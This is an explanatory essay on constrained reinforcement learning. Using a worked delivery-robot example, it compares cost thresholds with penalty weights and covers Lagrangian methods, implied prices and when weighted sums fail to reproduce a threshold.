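# Setting constraint thresholds and penalty weights from designer requirements

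## What do a threshold and a weight each ask the designer to supply?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it try actions and giving it a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. The agent gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and to control robots. In many applications, the people in charge also care about things besides the task score, such as collisions, joint wear, money spent and memory used. A designer can account for such a harm in training by capping it or by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Either way, someone must choose a number before training starts. A cap needs a threshold, which is the amount of harm allowed, and a penalty needs a weight, which sets how much reward is subtracted for a given amount of harm.

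### Reward and cost

Suppose a hospital runs a robot that carries samples between buildings. The robot earns a reward of one point for each trip it completes, and it sometimes collides with a trolley or a door frame. The designer wants it to seldom hit things. This is her requirement, which is what she wants to be true of the system before anyone has turned it into a number. To train the robot to meet the requirement, she needs a cost, which is a measured harm that she records separately from the reward. Here the cost is one unit per collision.

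In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei built this separation into Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot earns reward for reaching a goal, pressing the right button or pushing a box to a target. By default, its cost is 1 at any time step on which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard area or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. Across the 18 environments that contain hazards, a standard algorithm trained with a cap on cost exceeded that cap by only 2.6% as much, on average, as the same algorithm trained on reward alone, but it also earned only 24% as much reward.

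The hospital robot faces the same conflict on a smaller scale. Say that it has five ways of driving, with these invented weekly averages:

| Driving | Trips (reward) | Collisions (cost) | Trips minus 40 × collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Slow | 300 | 1 | 260 |
| Moderate | 360 | 2 | 280 |
| Brisk | 390 | 3 | 270 |
| Fast | 400 | 4 | 240 |

### The two formulations

Write R for the average reward of a policy and C for its average cost. With a threshold d, the designer sets the problem

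maximise R subject to C ≤ d.

With a weight λ (the Greek letter lambda), she sets the problem

maximise R − λC.

A threshold of d = 2 rules out the brisk and fast styles, and the best of the remaining three is moderate driving, at 360 trips. A weight of λ = 40 also selects moderate driving, as the last column of the table shows. A weight of 20 would have selected brisk driving, and a weight of 80 slow driving.

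The threshold is in units of cost, here collisions per week, and anyone with access to the incident log can check whether the robot meets it. The weight is in reward per unit of cost, here trips per collision, so choosing λ = 40 means accepting one more collision a week whenever it allows more than 40 extra trips. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, go further, saying that a threshold directly specifies the outcome wanted, while a weight "has no meaning on its own". The claim about weights is a little too strong for the hospital, where a manager could in principle say how much a trip is worth and how much harm a collision does, but it fits many simulated tasks better. In Safety Gym's benchmark tasks, part of the reward is a bonus for moving towards the goal, which the programmers added to make learning easier, and nobody has a view on how many of these bonus points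 a broken vase is worth.

If the hospital decides to award ten points per trip, the threshold of two collisions still selects moderate driving, but the weight needed to select it rises from 40 to 400. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state the general rule that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy under a given threshold unchanged but multiplies the matching weight by that constant. A designer who copies a weight from another project therefore also needs that project's reward scale, while a copied threshold keeps its meaning as long as both projects count cost in the same way.

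The threshold and the weight also differ in their effect on small harms. With d = 2, the first two collisions of the week carry no penalty and the third violates the constraint, whereas with λ = 40 every collision subtracts 40 points. Ray and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which further reduction no longer makes the system usefully safer. That is plausible for the temperature of a motor but less obviously true of a robot hitting people, where one collision is better than two whatever the threshold.

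A designer who has a level of cost in mind but can only set a weight must search for the weight that produces it. According to Ray and colleagues, an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe, and the designer cannot tell beforehand which weight matches which level of safety. In an example from outside robotics, Ramirez and colleagues wanted a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. They started with one weight that pruned too little and another that pruned too much, repeatedly halved the interval between them, and got a satisfactory network on the seventh complete training run.

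### The trade-off curve

On a plot with collisions on the horizontal axis and trips on the vertical axis, the five driving styles form a rising line that flattens towards the right. This line is the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which shows the best reward achievable at each level of cost. A robot that drove fast and cornered badly might manage 380 trips with five collisions. Its point would lie below the curve because brisk driving yields more trips and fewer collisions, so no sensible threshold or weight would lead to that style.

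To set a threshold, the designer chooses a position along the bottom axis and takes the highest point at or to the left of it. The slope of the curve at that point is the reward gained for each unit the designer loosens the threshold. To set a weight, the designer chooses the slope instead, and the slope determines the position. For the hospital robot, the designer can reach any of the five points with either a threshold or a weight, but some curves have points that only a threshold can select.

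A constraint is binding if loosening it would raise the reward, and slack otherwise. At d = 2 the constraint is binding, because allowing a third collision would bring 30 more trips. At d = 5 it is slack, because the robot already drives as fast as is useful with four collisions, so raising the limit would change nothing. A slack constraint can look like a safety measure while having no effect on what the system does.

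Real designers do not start with the curve, but they can estimate it with a weight sweep, training one system for each of many fixed weights and plotting the resulting rewards and costs. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports sweeps for eight simulated tasks, four of navigation and four of running under a speed constraint. Each sweep used 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, with results averaged over ten random starts. The curves differed in shape from task to task, and within a task some stretches were steep and others nearly flat. The whole study, which also tested methods that adjust the weight automatically, took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours. That much training is feasible with simulated robots, but few people would do it with a physical robot that breaks things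 while it learns.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model for the threshold formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) treats this model with engineering systems in mind. He considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that minimises one cost while keeping others under stated limits.

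An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states (where the robot is and what surrounds it), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. It usually also has a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, which assign a cost to each transition, and a threshold for each cost function. A policy is feasible if its expected total for each cost is at or below the threshold. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

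The word "expected" in that definition makes d a limit on an average, so three weeks without collisions followed by one with eight would satisfy a threshold of two a week. Ray and colleagues list stricter variants, including a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount and a limit on the average cost of the worst cases. Discounting also changes what d means. If the designer multiplies costs by a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, a collision a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a collision, and d no longer refers to anything one could count in a log. Ray and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by constraining the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, which is one complete run of the task.

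### How a Lagrangian method uses the threshold

Stating the constrained problem does not solve it, and most learning algorithms can only push a single score upwards. The Lagrangian method gets round this by turning the threshold problem into a series of weight problems. It works with the expression

R − λ(C − d),

which the agent tries to make large by changing its policy while a second update adjusts λ. In this role λ goes by the name of Lagrange multiplier.

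One round runs as follows. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and the training program records the average cost C. The program then updates the weight by the rule

new λ = λ + η(C − d), or 0 if that comes out negative,

where η (eta) is a step size, a small positive number that sets how quickly λ moves. If the cost was above the threshold, λ goes up; if there was room to spare, it goes down. Finally the program adjusts the policy so as to increase R − λC with the new weight, and the next round begins.

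In a simplified example, the hospital robot adapts fully within each round, with d = 2, η = 8 and λ starting at 0. With no penalty for collisions, the robot drives fast and has four of them, so λ rises by 8 × (4 − 2) to 16. At that weight brisk driving scores highest, with three collisions, and λ rises to 24. The robot still drives briskly, so λ rises to 32. Moderate driving now scores highest, and its two collisions equal the threshold, so λ stops changing. If λ starts at 70 instead, the robot drives slowly and λ falls to 62 and then to 54, where moderate driving again scores highest. The final weights differ, but the behaviour is the same because any weight between 30 and 60 selects moderate driving. If d = 3 and λ starts at 0, the procedure stops at λ = 16 with the robot driving briskly.

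Over those rounds, the method learns the weight and the policy but keeps the threshold d fixed at the value it was given. Stooke and colleagues describe the method in control engineering terms, with the threshold as the setpoint, the value a controller is set to maintain, like the temperature someone sets on a thermostat.

In real training, unlike in the example, the agent adapts only partly in each round and the measured cost is noisy, so the weight λ tends to keep rising after the cost has begun to fall, and then to drop too far. Stooke and colleagues saw these swings in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. They damped the swings by making λ also respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is growing. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) applies a controller of the same family to dialogue agents that can overspend on compensation. It adjusts λ during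 training but fixes the spending limit in advance.

The designer must also supply the step size η, but a poor step size does less damage than a poor weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. Of 20 step sizes spread over six orders of magnitude, 15 met the requirement, and the five smallest failed because the weight grew too slowly for the training time allowed. None of the same 20 values worked as a fixed weight, although the researchers acknowledge that a finer grid might well have contained one that did.

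### Penalties on the excess alone

A fixed weight is what remains of the Lagrangian method when η is zero. The term λd is then a constant that affects no decision, so the threshold drops out of the problem altogether. There is a third kind of penalty, easily confused with the fixed weight, that keeps it:

maximise R − λ × max(0, C − d).

This penalizes only cost above the threshold. With d = 2 and a weight of 40, moderate driving keeps its full 360 points, brisk driving is penalized for one collision and scores 350, and fast driving is penalized for two and scores 320. Moderate driving still wins if the weight is raised to 1,000, whereas an ordinary fixed weight of 1,000 would reduce the robot to a crawl. The designer supplies both numbers here, but the weight only has to be large enough (above 30 in this case), and the threshold determines how the robot drives. Ramirez and colleagues count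 classical penalties on violations among the proper methods for constrained problems and exempt them from their criticism of fixed weights. Only a penalty on violations requires the designer to state an acceptable level of harm, and published work does not always make clear which kind of penalty it uses.

### The number nobody learns

Sometimes the problem determines the threshold. A model meant for a phone has to fit in the phone's memory, so the engineer can read the limit off the hardware. Collisions have no such ready-made limit. Safety Gym supplies the costs but deliberately leaves the threshold to the human designer. Its formal definition calls the threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter", using the same term that researchers use for a step size. Spoor and colleagues observe that in practice people often set it to an arbitrary value without considering how restrictive it is for the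 task. But in the hospital, choosing d = 3 over d = 1 means 390 trips instead of 300, and three collisions a week instead of one. The designer has to make that choice, because no amount of training will.

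## Does a constraint remove the trade-off or move it into the threshold?

With a constraint, the algorithm finds the penalty weight, but in most cases the designer still chooses between usefulness and safety when she sets the threshold, often without seeing what she is giving up. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post in which Achiam, Ray and Amodei announced their robot tasks, claims that with a constraint "we don't have to pick trade-offs", because the designer picks an outcome and the algorithm works out the trade-off that leads to it. That is right about the weight but, in most cases, wrong about the choice between usefulness and safety.

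### The collision fine

In the post's example, a self-driving car earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If the pay per trip is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car stays within that rate. This is the Lagrangian method, and the fine is the weight λ.

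This spares the designer from searching through many possible penalties. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, even if it produces a safe final policy. A constraint can also cover training, although a Lagrangian method that starts with no penalty will still break the limit in its first rounds.

A designer who sets an "acceptable" collision rate has already compared trips with collisions, at least roughly, before training begins. If she accepts one collision per million kilometres, she does so because she wants the trips. If the trips were worthless, she would accept none, since a car that never leaves the garage has no collisions.

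### An objection and its answer

Ray and colleagues discuss a related objection about alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. Critics point out that a designer can easily write a reward function that leads to behaviour she did not want. In constrained reinforcement learning she must also write a cost function, which she can get wrong too. On this view, constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around". If the hospital robot's cost function counts bumped trolleys but not patients who have to jump aside, a cap on the cost will not protect the patients.

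Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with other proposed alignment methods. Methods that learn a reward function from human judgements could learn a cost function in the same way. The researchers also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A reward function for assembling widgets is of little help to a robot that assembles doodads, whereas a cost for hitting a human applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but Safety Gym does not test it, since its programmers wrote all the costs by hand.

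The objection and the reply both concern the cost function, but the argument about reuse is weaker for the threshold. A rescue robot and a robot that delivers magazines can share a cost for hitting people, but it would be odd to give them the same threshold, because more is at stake in a rescue.

Setting one cost limit for several environments can mean accepting a very different loss of reward in each. Ray and colleagues used the same limit in all 18 Safety Gym environments with hazards. In the nine with fewer hazards, the constrained algorithm earned 35% as much reward as the unconstrained one. In the nine more crowded ones it earned 13%, and with the four-legged robot it earned practically nothing. Part of the loss arose because the algorithm had trouble learning to walk under a constraint, so these figures overstate how much reward must be given up for safety.

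### Deriving the implied price

A short argument gives the exact rate at which a threshold exchanges harm for reward. Write V(d) for the best reward achievable with a cost of at most d, which is the height of the trade-off curve at d. Suppose that some weight λ selects a policy with a cost of exactly d, so that its reward is V(d). Since this policy is the best one at that weight, every other policy, with reward R and cost C, satisfies

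R − λC ≤ V(d) − λd, or equivalently R ≤ V(d) + λ(C − d).

Now let the designer change the threshold from d to d′. Every policy open to her has C ≤ d′, so even the best of them obeys

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ that passes through the point she started from. The inequality means the trade-off curve touches this line at d and never rises above it. A smooth curve that touches a line without crossing it has the same slope as the line at that point, so the slope of V at d is λ. This slope, the reward gained per unit of loosening, is the implied price, which economists call the shadow price.

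The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) starts instead from the geometry of the best point, where no small change that keeps the constrained quantity fixed can increase the reward. Suppose the hospital robot can save time either by speeding up in corridors or by cutting corners. If cutting corners gained 8 points of reward per extra collision and speeding gained 5, the robot could cut more corners, slow down in the corridors and get more reward with the same number of collisions. So at the best point, every way of trading safety for reward gains the same reward per extra collision, and that rate is the Lagrange multiplier.

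A designer who sets several thresholds also sets a trade-off rate for each. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by searching a graph of linked facts, with separate limits on the links it retrieves, the steps it takes and the amount of text it processes. The multiplier on the step limit is the gain in accuracy from allowing one more step on average.

### A robot with a smooth curve

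Take a robot that earns points for prompt deliveries. Its best reward is 20√c points if it has c collisions per 1,000 trips, up to c = 25. There it reaches 100 points, and further collisions bring nothing. These figures are invented, but the shape is a common one, with steep gains at first that later tail off. Below 25, the slope of 20√d is 10/√d, which gives the following prices:

| Threshold d (collisions per 1,000 trips) | Best reward | Implied price (points per collision) |
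|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 |
| 16 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 0 |

At a threshold of 4, allowing a fifth collision would gain about 4.7 points, and preventing the fourth would lose about 5.4. The rate of 5 points per collision lies between these because it applies to very small changes. A designer who knows the curve and settles on 4 is acting as if a collision were about as bad as losing five points. If she doesn't know the curve, her threshold implies the same rate without her having chosen it.

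The designer could have reached the same result with a weight. Maximising 20√c − λc gives c = 100/λ² for any weight above 2, so λ = 5 gives four collisions and λ = 10 gives one. A Lagrangian method given d = 4 would end up at λ = 5, and she could read that weight off the finished training run. The reading is less exact when the curve has corners. With the five driving styles, the method stopped at λ = 32 or λ = 54 depending on where it started, and both weights are valid.

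The same threshold can have different multipliers in different places. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) treats constraints that must hold at every data point instead of on average, and in that setting the multiplier varies from point to point. Suppose the hospital allows four collisions per 1,000 trips in every building, and the multiplier is 2 in a building with wide corridors and 10 in a crowded one. Moving part of the allowance to the crowded building would raise the total reward without adding collisions overall, but the people in that building would bear more of the risk. By setting the same limit everywhere, the designer rules out that exchange, even if she never considered it.

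Some researchers openly make the trade-off when they choose the threshold. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on training a language model to be helpful while keeping measured harmfulness below a cap. Looser caps gave higher helpfulness scores and lower harmlessness scores. After comparing several caps, the researchers chose 1.495 "to achieve a good helpfulness-harmlessness trade-off". The algorithm adjusted the penalty weight automatically, but the researchers still decided how much harmfulness to accept.

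An algorithm can also help choose the threshold if someone specifies a penalty for loosening it. Hounie and colleagues (2023) proposed resilient constrained learning, which loosens a constraint that proves too strict. In the version that *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes, exceeding the original threshold by u adds a penalty of (β/2)u², which grows at a rate of βu. For the robot with d = 3 and β = 5, the method would loosen the threshold by one collision, to d = 4, where the rate at which loosening improves the objective and the rate at which it adds to the penalty are both 5. With β = 2.5, it would loosen the threshold to about 4.8. The designer no longer has to get the threshold exactly right, but β now determines how far it moves.

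### Slack constraints

When the limit is above 25 collisions per 1,000 trips, the implied penalty weight on the robot's collisions is zero. A limit of 30 would be slack, so it would not reduce reward or improve safety.

If the fastest route through the hospital happens to be empty, the robot may earn its full reward with hardly any collisions. Usefulness and safety then do not conflict, so the constraint has no trade-off to remove, and a robot trained on reward alone would be as safe. The limit can still be worth having as insurance, because it will start to bind if a new ward opens along the route.

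But if the robot does have 25 collisions, someone has to decide whether that is tolerable, and leaving the limit at 30 means deciding that it is.

### The saturation point

Ray and colleagues' best argument for thresholds is that there is a saturation point, below which reducing harm further no longer matters. Achiam, one of the three, repeats this argument in his later thesis. If they are right about a given harm, the designer has a reason for her threshold that does not depend on comparing harm with reward.

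The argument settles only half of the question. Suppose that the hospital's maintenance crew can repair the damage from four collisions per 1,000 trips on its normal rounds, and that each further collision requires a call-out that is as bad as losing k points. The designer then has no reason to set the threshold below 4, but whether she should set it higher depends on k. If k is 6, she should stop at 4, because allowing another collision would gain less than 5 points. If k is 4, she should loosen the threshold to 6.25, where the gain has fallen to 4 points per additional collision.

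So the saturation point is the right threshold only if harm rises steeply enough just above it. To know that, the designer still has to compare harm with reward, but the comparison is much easier than the one she would need to set a weight. She only has to be confident that a call-out is worse than losing 5 points, not whether it is as bad as losing 6 or 60. For a motor that burns out a few degrees above its rated temperature, hardly anyone would need to do the calculation.

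Safety Gym's costs do not obviously have a saturation point. Ray and colleagues compare agents by their average cost over all of training, counting every unsafe act, including those within the limit. They say equal sums of costs typically mean equal risk. If so, going from ten broken vases to five is worth as much as going from thirty to twenty-five. Their comparison measures safety during training, not the finished agent's behaviour, but it is hard to see why a broken vase should matter during training and not afterwards.

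### Limits that come from outside

OpenAI's post suggests constraining a car's driving "to match traffic safety standards". A company that has to comply with such a standard does not choose the threshold. Its engineers can work out the trade-off the limit implies, but they cannot legally loosen the limit in response. The people who wrote the standard already settled that trade-off when they decided how much danger to tolerate for the sake of travel. The same goes for a phone's memory limit, which the manufacturer chose after considering what customers would pay.

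Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bases his support for constraints on this kind of prior work. In nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineering, he writes, practitioners identify hazards, which are conditions likely to lead to losses if nobody controls them. They assess each risk by its severity and frequency, then state the safety requirements that must hold for the risk to count as controlled. They start this work early in a project and revisit the requirements at scheduled reviews. Their standards come from decades of trial and error. A team that receives a threshold from such a process has good reason to keep it, since it probably reflects more accidents than the team will ever see.

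In the same thesis, Achiam complains that most AI safety researchers hardly know these practices, and he calls for standard procedures for analysing the hazards of AI systems. He also concedes that Safety Gym's hazards are crude and of no use for judging whether a real system is safe to deploy. Where no outside standard exists, the designer has to choose the threshold. Even an outside standard often sets only the maximum. If the law allows four collisions, the hospital may still ask for two, and it then has to decide whether the stricter limit is worth the trade-off.

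### Refusing any exchange rate

Some designers will say that no number of prompt deliveries makes up for an injured patient. They can express this by setting the threshold as low as possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint hard if its threshold equals the lowest cost any course of events could have, which researchers commonly take to be zero, and soft if the threshold is higher.

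How much service a hard constraint of zero collisions removes depends on the trade-off curve. The robot with five driving styles could crawl, making 200 trips a week without a collision, so the hospital would keep half of the service. The robot with the smooth curve earns 20√0 = 0 points at a threshold of zero, so it stays parked. Its implied penalty weight, 10/√d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, so no finite weight reduces collisions to exactly zero. Even λ = 1,000 would leave one collision in ten million trips.

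This is the strongest case for saying that the trade-off is gone, because the designer would accept any loss of reward. Other people may still face a trade-off. If the parked robot was carrying blood samples, some patients will wait longer for a diagnosis, and refusing to trade injuries for deliveries becomes a choice between two ways of harming patients. The hospital would then need a second constraint, on late results, with its own threshold.

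The refusal is also harder to defend at a soft threshold. A designer who allows four collisions and says that nothing could justify a fifth has already accepted four in return for 40 points. She may still be right to treat the limit as firm once it is set, just as a household can weigh its expenses to set a budget and then refuse to reconsider it in every shop. Ray and colleagues similarly rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their rewards. Such a rule prevents a high reward from outweighing a violation during training, but it cannot justify the limit.

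### Who can see the number change

In the revised version of their paper, Ramirez and colleagues make an argument for thresholds that holds despite all of this. A stated threshold is a claim about the system that is either true or false, so other people can check it and contest it. With a fixed weight, there is no such claim to check, and someone who wants to relax the requirement can lower the weight and make the change look like ordinary tuning. In their example, the developers of a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally might accept a small gap between the groups in return for accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

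The robot with the smooth curve shows how this could happen. A manager under pressure to speed up deliveries lowers λ from 5 to 4. The reward rises from 40 points to 50, and collisions rise from 4 to 6.25 per 1,000 trips. Anyone reading the project's records sees only that a coefficient has dropped by one. To get the same result with a threshold, the manager would have to raise the collision limit from 4 to 6.25 per 1,000 trips, and a safety officer would see at once that the change allowed more collisions.

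This gives the designer a good reason to state a threshold even if she arrived at it by a trade-off. The benefit comes from stating the threshold, though, not from the training method. A hospital would be just as accountable if it published a limit of four collisions, trained its robots with fixed weights and rejected any robot that exceeded the limit. A threshold can also be tuned quietly. The researchers who chose 1.495 for their language model compared results at several values, which is how people tune weights too. Few outsiders could say whether 1.495 units of a learned harmfulness score is a lot.

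A threshold alone also doesn't show how much reward would be lost by tightening it. A critic who reads that the hospital allows four collisions cannot tell that a limit of one would halve the reward, from 40 points to 20. If the hospital also published the rate implied by the threshold, in points lost per collision avoided, she could at least see roughly how much reward a slightly stricter limit would lose, and argue about whether it was worth it.

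Ramirez and colleagues limit their case for constraints to non-negotiable requirements. For a soft preference, or a stand-in measure with no clear acceptable level, they think a penalty may fit better, because a constraint would set a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. For example, it is better for the robot's wheels to be quieter, but there is no particular decibel level at which their noise becomes unacceptable.

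If the hospital insists on at most four collisions per 1,000 trips but would still like fewer, the designer can combine a constraint with a penalty by maximising R − λC subject to C ≤ 4. With λ = 8, the robot has about 1.6 collisions per 1,000 trips, so the limit has no effect. With λ = 3, it would have about 11 without the limit, so the limit holds it at 4.

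## When can no weight reproduce what a threshold achieves?

The derivation of the implied price assumed that some weight selects a policy with a cost of exactly d. This was true at every point on the hospital robot's curve, because each extra collision gained fewer trips than the one before. If the gains do not shrink steadily, a threshold can select a policy that no weight selects.

Suppose a software update reduces the yield of moderate driving from 360 trips a week to 340 and leaves the other four styles unchanged. With a threshold of two collisions, the designer still gets moderate driving, since slow driving yields only 300 trips. To get it with a weight, she needs 340 − 2λ to exceed the 300 − λ of slow driving, which requires λ to be below 40. She also needs it to exceed the 390 − 3λ of brisk driving, which requires λ to be above 50, so no weight selects moderate driving. If she lowers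 the weight from 60, the robot drives slowly until λ reaches 45, then switches to brisk driving, and collisions rise from one a week to three.

### Convex problems

Ramirez and colleagues give a standard guarantee for convex problems, stated for minimising a loss instead of maximising a reward. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. If the loss and the cost are both convex, and the constrained solution has a Lagrange multiplier λ*, then that solution also minimises loss + λ* × cost. By definition, λ* makes the slope of this sum zero at the constrained solution. The sum is convex because both of its terms are, so any point where its slope is zero is a minimum.

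The designer still has to know λ*, which she rarely does before training. The penalized loss may also be flat around its minimum, in which case several solutions tie and some may violate the threshold. A strictly convex loss, meaning a convex one whose graph has no straight stretches, rules out such ties, but the losses used to train neural networks are seldom convex at all.

### A problem that defeats every weight

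Ramirez and colleagues adapt a small example from Degrave and Korshunova in which the guarantee fails completely. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise the loss, cos x, while keeping the cost, sin x, at or below a threshold ε between 0 and 1. As x grows, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the cost rises from 0 to 1, so the best choice is the largest x that the threshold allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6, x is about 0.64 and the loss is 0.8.

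With a weight c, the designer minimises cos x + c sin x instead. The second derivative of this sum, −cos x − c sin x, is negative throughout the interval, so the graph is an arch and its lowest point is at one of the ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the cost is 1 and breaks the threshold. If c is above 1, the minimum moves to 0, where there is no cost but the loss is at its maximum. At c = 1, both ends are minima.

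Knowing the multiplier does not help. It is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.75 for ε = 0.6. With c = 0.75, the weighted sum is 1.25 at the constrained solution, 1 at one end of the arch and 0.75 at the other. The constrained solution has the highest sum on the arch, so using the correct multiplier as the weight makes the correct answer the worst choice available. Loosening the threshold slightly would still lower the loss at a rate of 0.75, but an optimiser minimising the weighted sum moves away from the constrained solution.

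### Tilted lines and vertical lines

On the plot of trips against collisions, a weight of λ makes all points on a line with slope λ equally good, because R − λC is the same along the line. Maximising R − λC means sliding the line upwards, with its slope fixed, until it is about to leave the achievable points. The last point it touches is the policy that the weight selects. With the altered hospital curve and a slope of 45, the line touches both slow and brisk driving, and moderate driving sits five trips below it. Changing the slope makes the line pivot on one of those two points, so no weight selects moderate driving.

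A string pulled tight over the top of the curve touches exactly the points that some weight can select. The string traces the curve's convex envelope. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the usual terms, calling points that a weighted sum can reach "supported" and the rest "unsupported". In the example with sines and cosines, the plot of loss against cost is a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner where both are low, so a string pulled tight on that side touches only the two ends. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes this drift towards extreme solutions and calls weighted sums problematic when nobody knows the shape of the curve in advance. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits the result to Koski in 1985 and to Das and Dennis's *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (1997).

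A threshold corresponds to a vertical line on the same plot. In multi-objective optimisation, the epsilon-constraint method uses thresholds to trace the curve. It optimises one quantity while capping the others at chosen levels, then repeats this with different levels. The method can reach every point on the curve, whatever its shape. Setting the threshold to a point's cost makes that point optimal, because if another policy earned more reward at no greater cost, the point would not be on the curve.

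Using thresholds also has drawbacks. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) compares methods for finding the best layout of material in a structure. Evenly spaced thresholds generally gave more evenly spaced solutions than evenly spaced weights did, but a threshold can be impossible to meet, and thresholds too loose to affect the result all give the same solution. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) adds that using thresholds takes more computing.

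It is hard to say how often dents matter in practice. Mitchell and Sastry, who planned paths with weighted sums, conceded that the approach "may fail to detect a feasible path even if one exists" but reported no trouble from it in their experiments. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) quotes them and then shows dents in a published test problem. A designer cannot easily check her own case either. Ramirez and colleagues point out that she would have to solve the constrained problem first to learn whether the curve is dented near her threshold. The theory also assumes that the optimiser finds the best solution overall. If the optimiser stops at a local optimum instead, a weighted sum can end up inside a dent, as *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) notes.

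### Filling the dents by mixing policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent can remove the dents in the trade-off curve by choosing at random between policies. Suppose a robot has a cautious policy with reward 10 and cost 0, and a bold policy with reward 30 and cost 40. If the cost threshold is 10, the bold policy exceeds it and the cautious one leaves the whole allowance unused. The robot can instead pick a policy at random before each run, choosing the cautious one 75% of the time and the bold one 25% of the time. Its average cost is then 0.25 × 40 = 10, and its average reward is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15. A constrained Markov decision process limits only the average cost, so this mixture is allowed, and it earns the highest average reward possible with these two policies.

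By changing the odds, the robot can reach any point on the straight line between the two policies. The hospital could do the same with slow and brisk driving. Choosing between them by coin toss each week would average 345 trips and two collisions, which is better than moderate driving after the update.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved the general result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They describe a policy by the share of its discounted time that it spends taking each action in each state. Its reward and its cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies and any weighting, there is a third policy whose shares are the weighted average of theirs, so its reward and cost are the same weighted average of their rewards and costs. The trade-off curve therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. *Traversing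 Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) describes the set of achievable values as a convex polytope, which with one reward and one cost is a polygon with no dents.

The "duality gap" in the title is the difference between the lowest upper bound that any weight gives on the constrained reward and the best reward the agent can earn under the threshold. For any weight λ, the highest achievable value of R − λ(C − d) is an upper bound because a policy with C ≤ d loses nothing through the second term. In the example, the cautious policy scores 10 + 10λ and the bold one 30 − 30λ. The larger of these scores is lowest at λ = 0.5, where both equal 15. The mixture earns a reward of 15, so the gap is zero. Without mixing, the robot could earn only the cautious policy's 10 under the threshold, and the gap would be 5.

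The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets the constraint with room to spare. It also assumes the agent can use any randomised policy. If a neural network can only approximate such policies, the gap is at most proportional to the approximation error. However, Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use cannot approximate all of these policies, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread around it. For example, a robot with such a network cannot pass a trolley on the left half the time and on the right the other half, because averaging the two actions would steer it into the trolley.

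The result can also fail if the designer wants a guarantee for the worst case over a range of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value.

### Why one fixed weight still fails

Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and thresholds trace the same trade-off curve. They are right about the curve, but this doesn't guarantee that a weight will find the same policy as a threshold. At λ = 0.5, the cautious policy scores 10, the bold one scores 30 − 20 = 10, and the 75/25 mixture scores 15 − 5 = 10. Every other mixture also scores 10. If the weight is slightly higher, the robot is always cautious, and if it is slightly lower, the robot is always bold. A weight of 0.5 therefore gives the right value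 for the constrained problem but doesn't identify the policy that solves it.

Two years later, the same four researchers made this point with a three-location example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). From the central location, an agent must move to one of two outer ones, where it can either stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outer location and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. The agent can solve this problem by choosing between its two options with equal probability at every step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each location.

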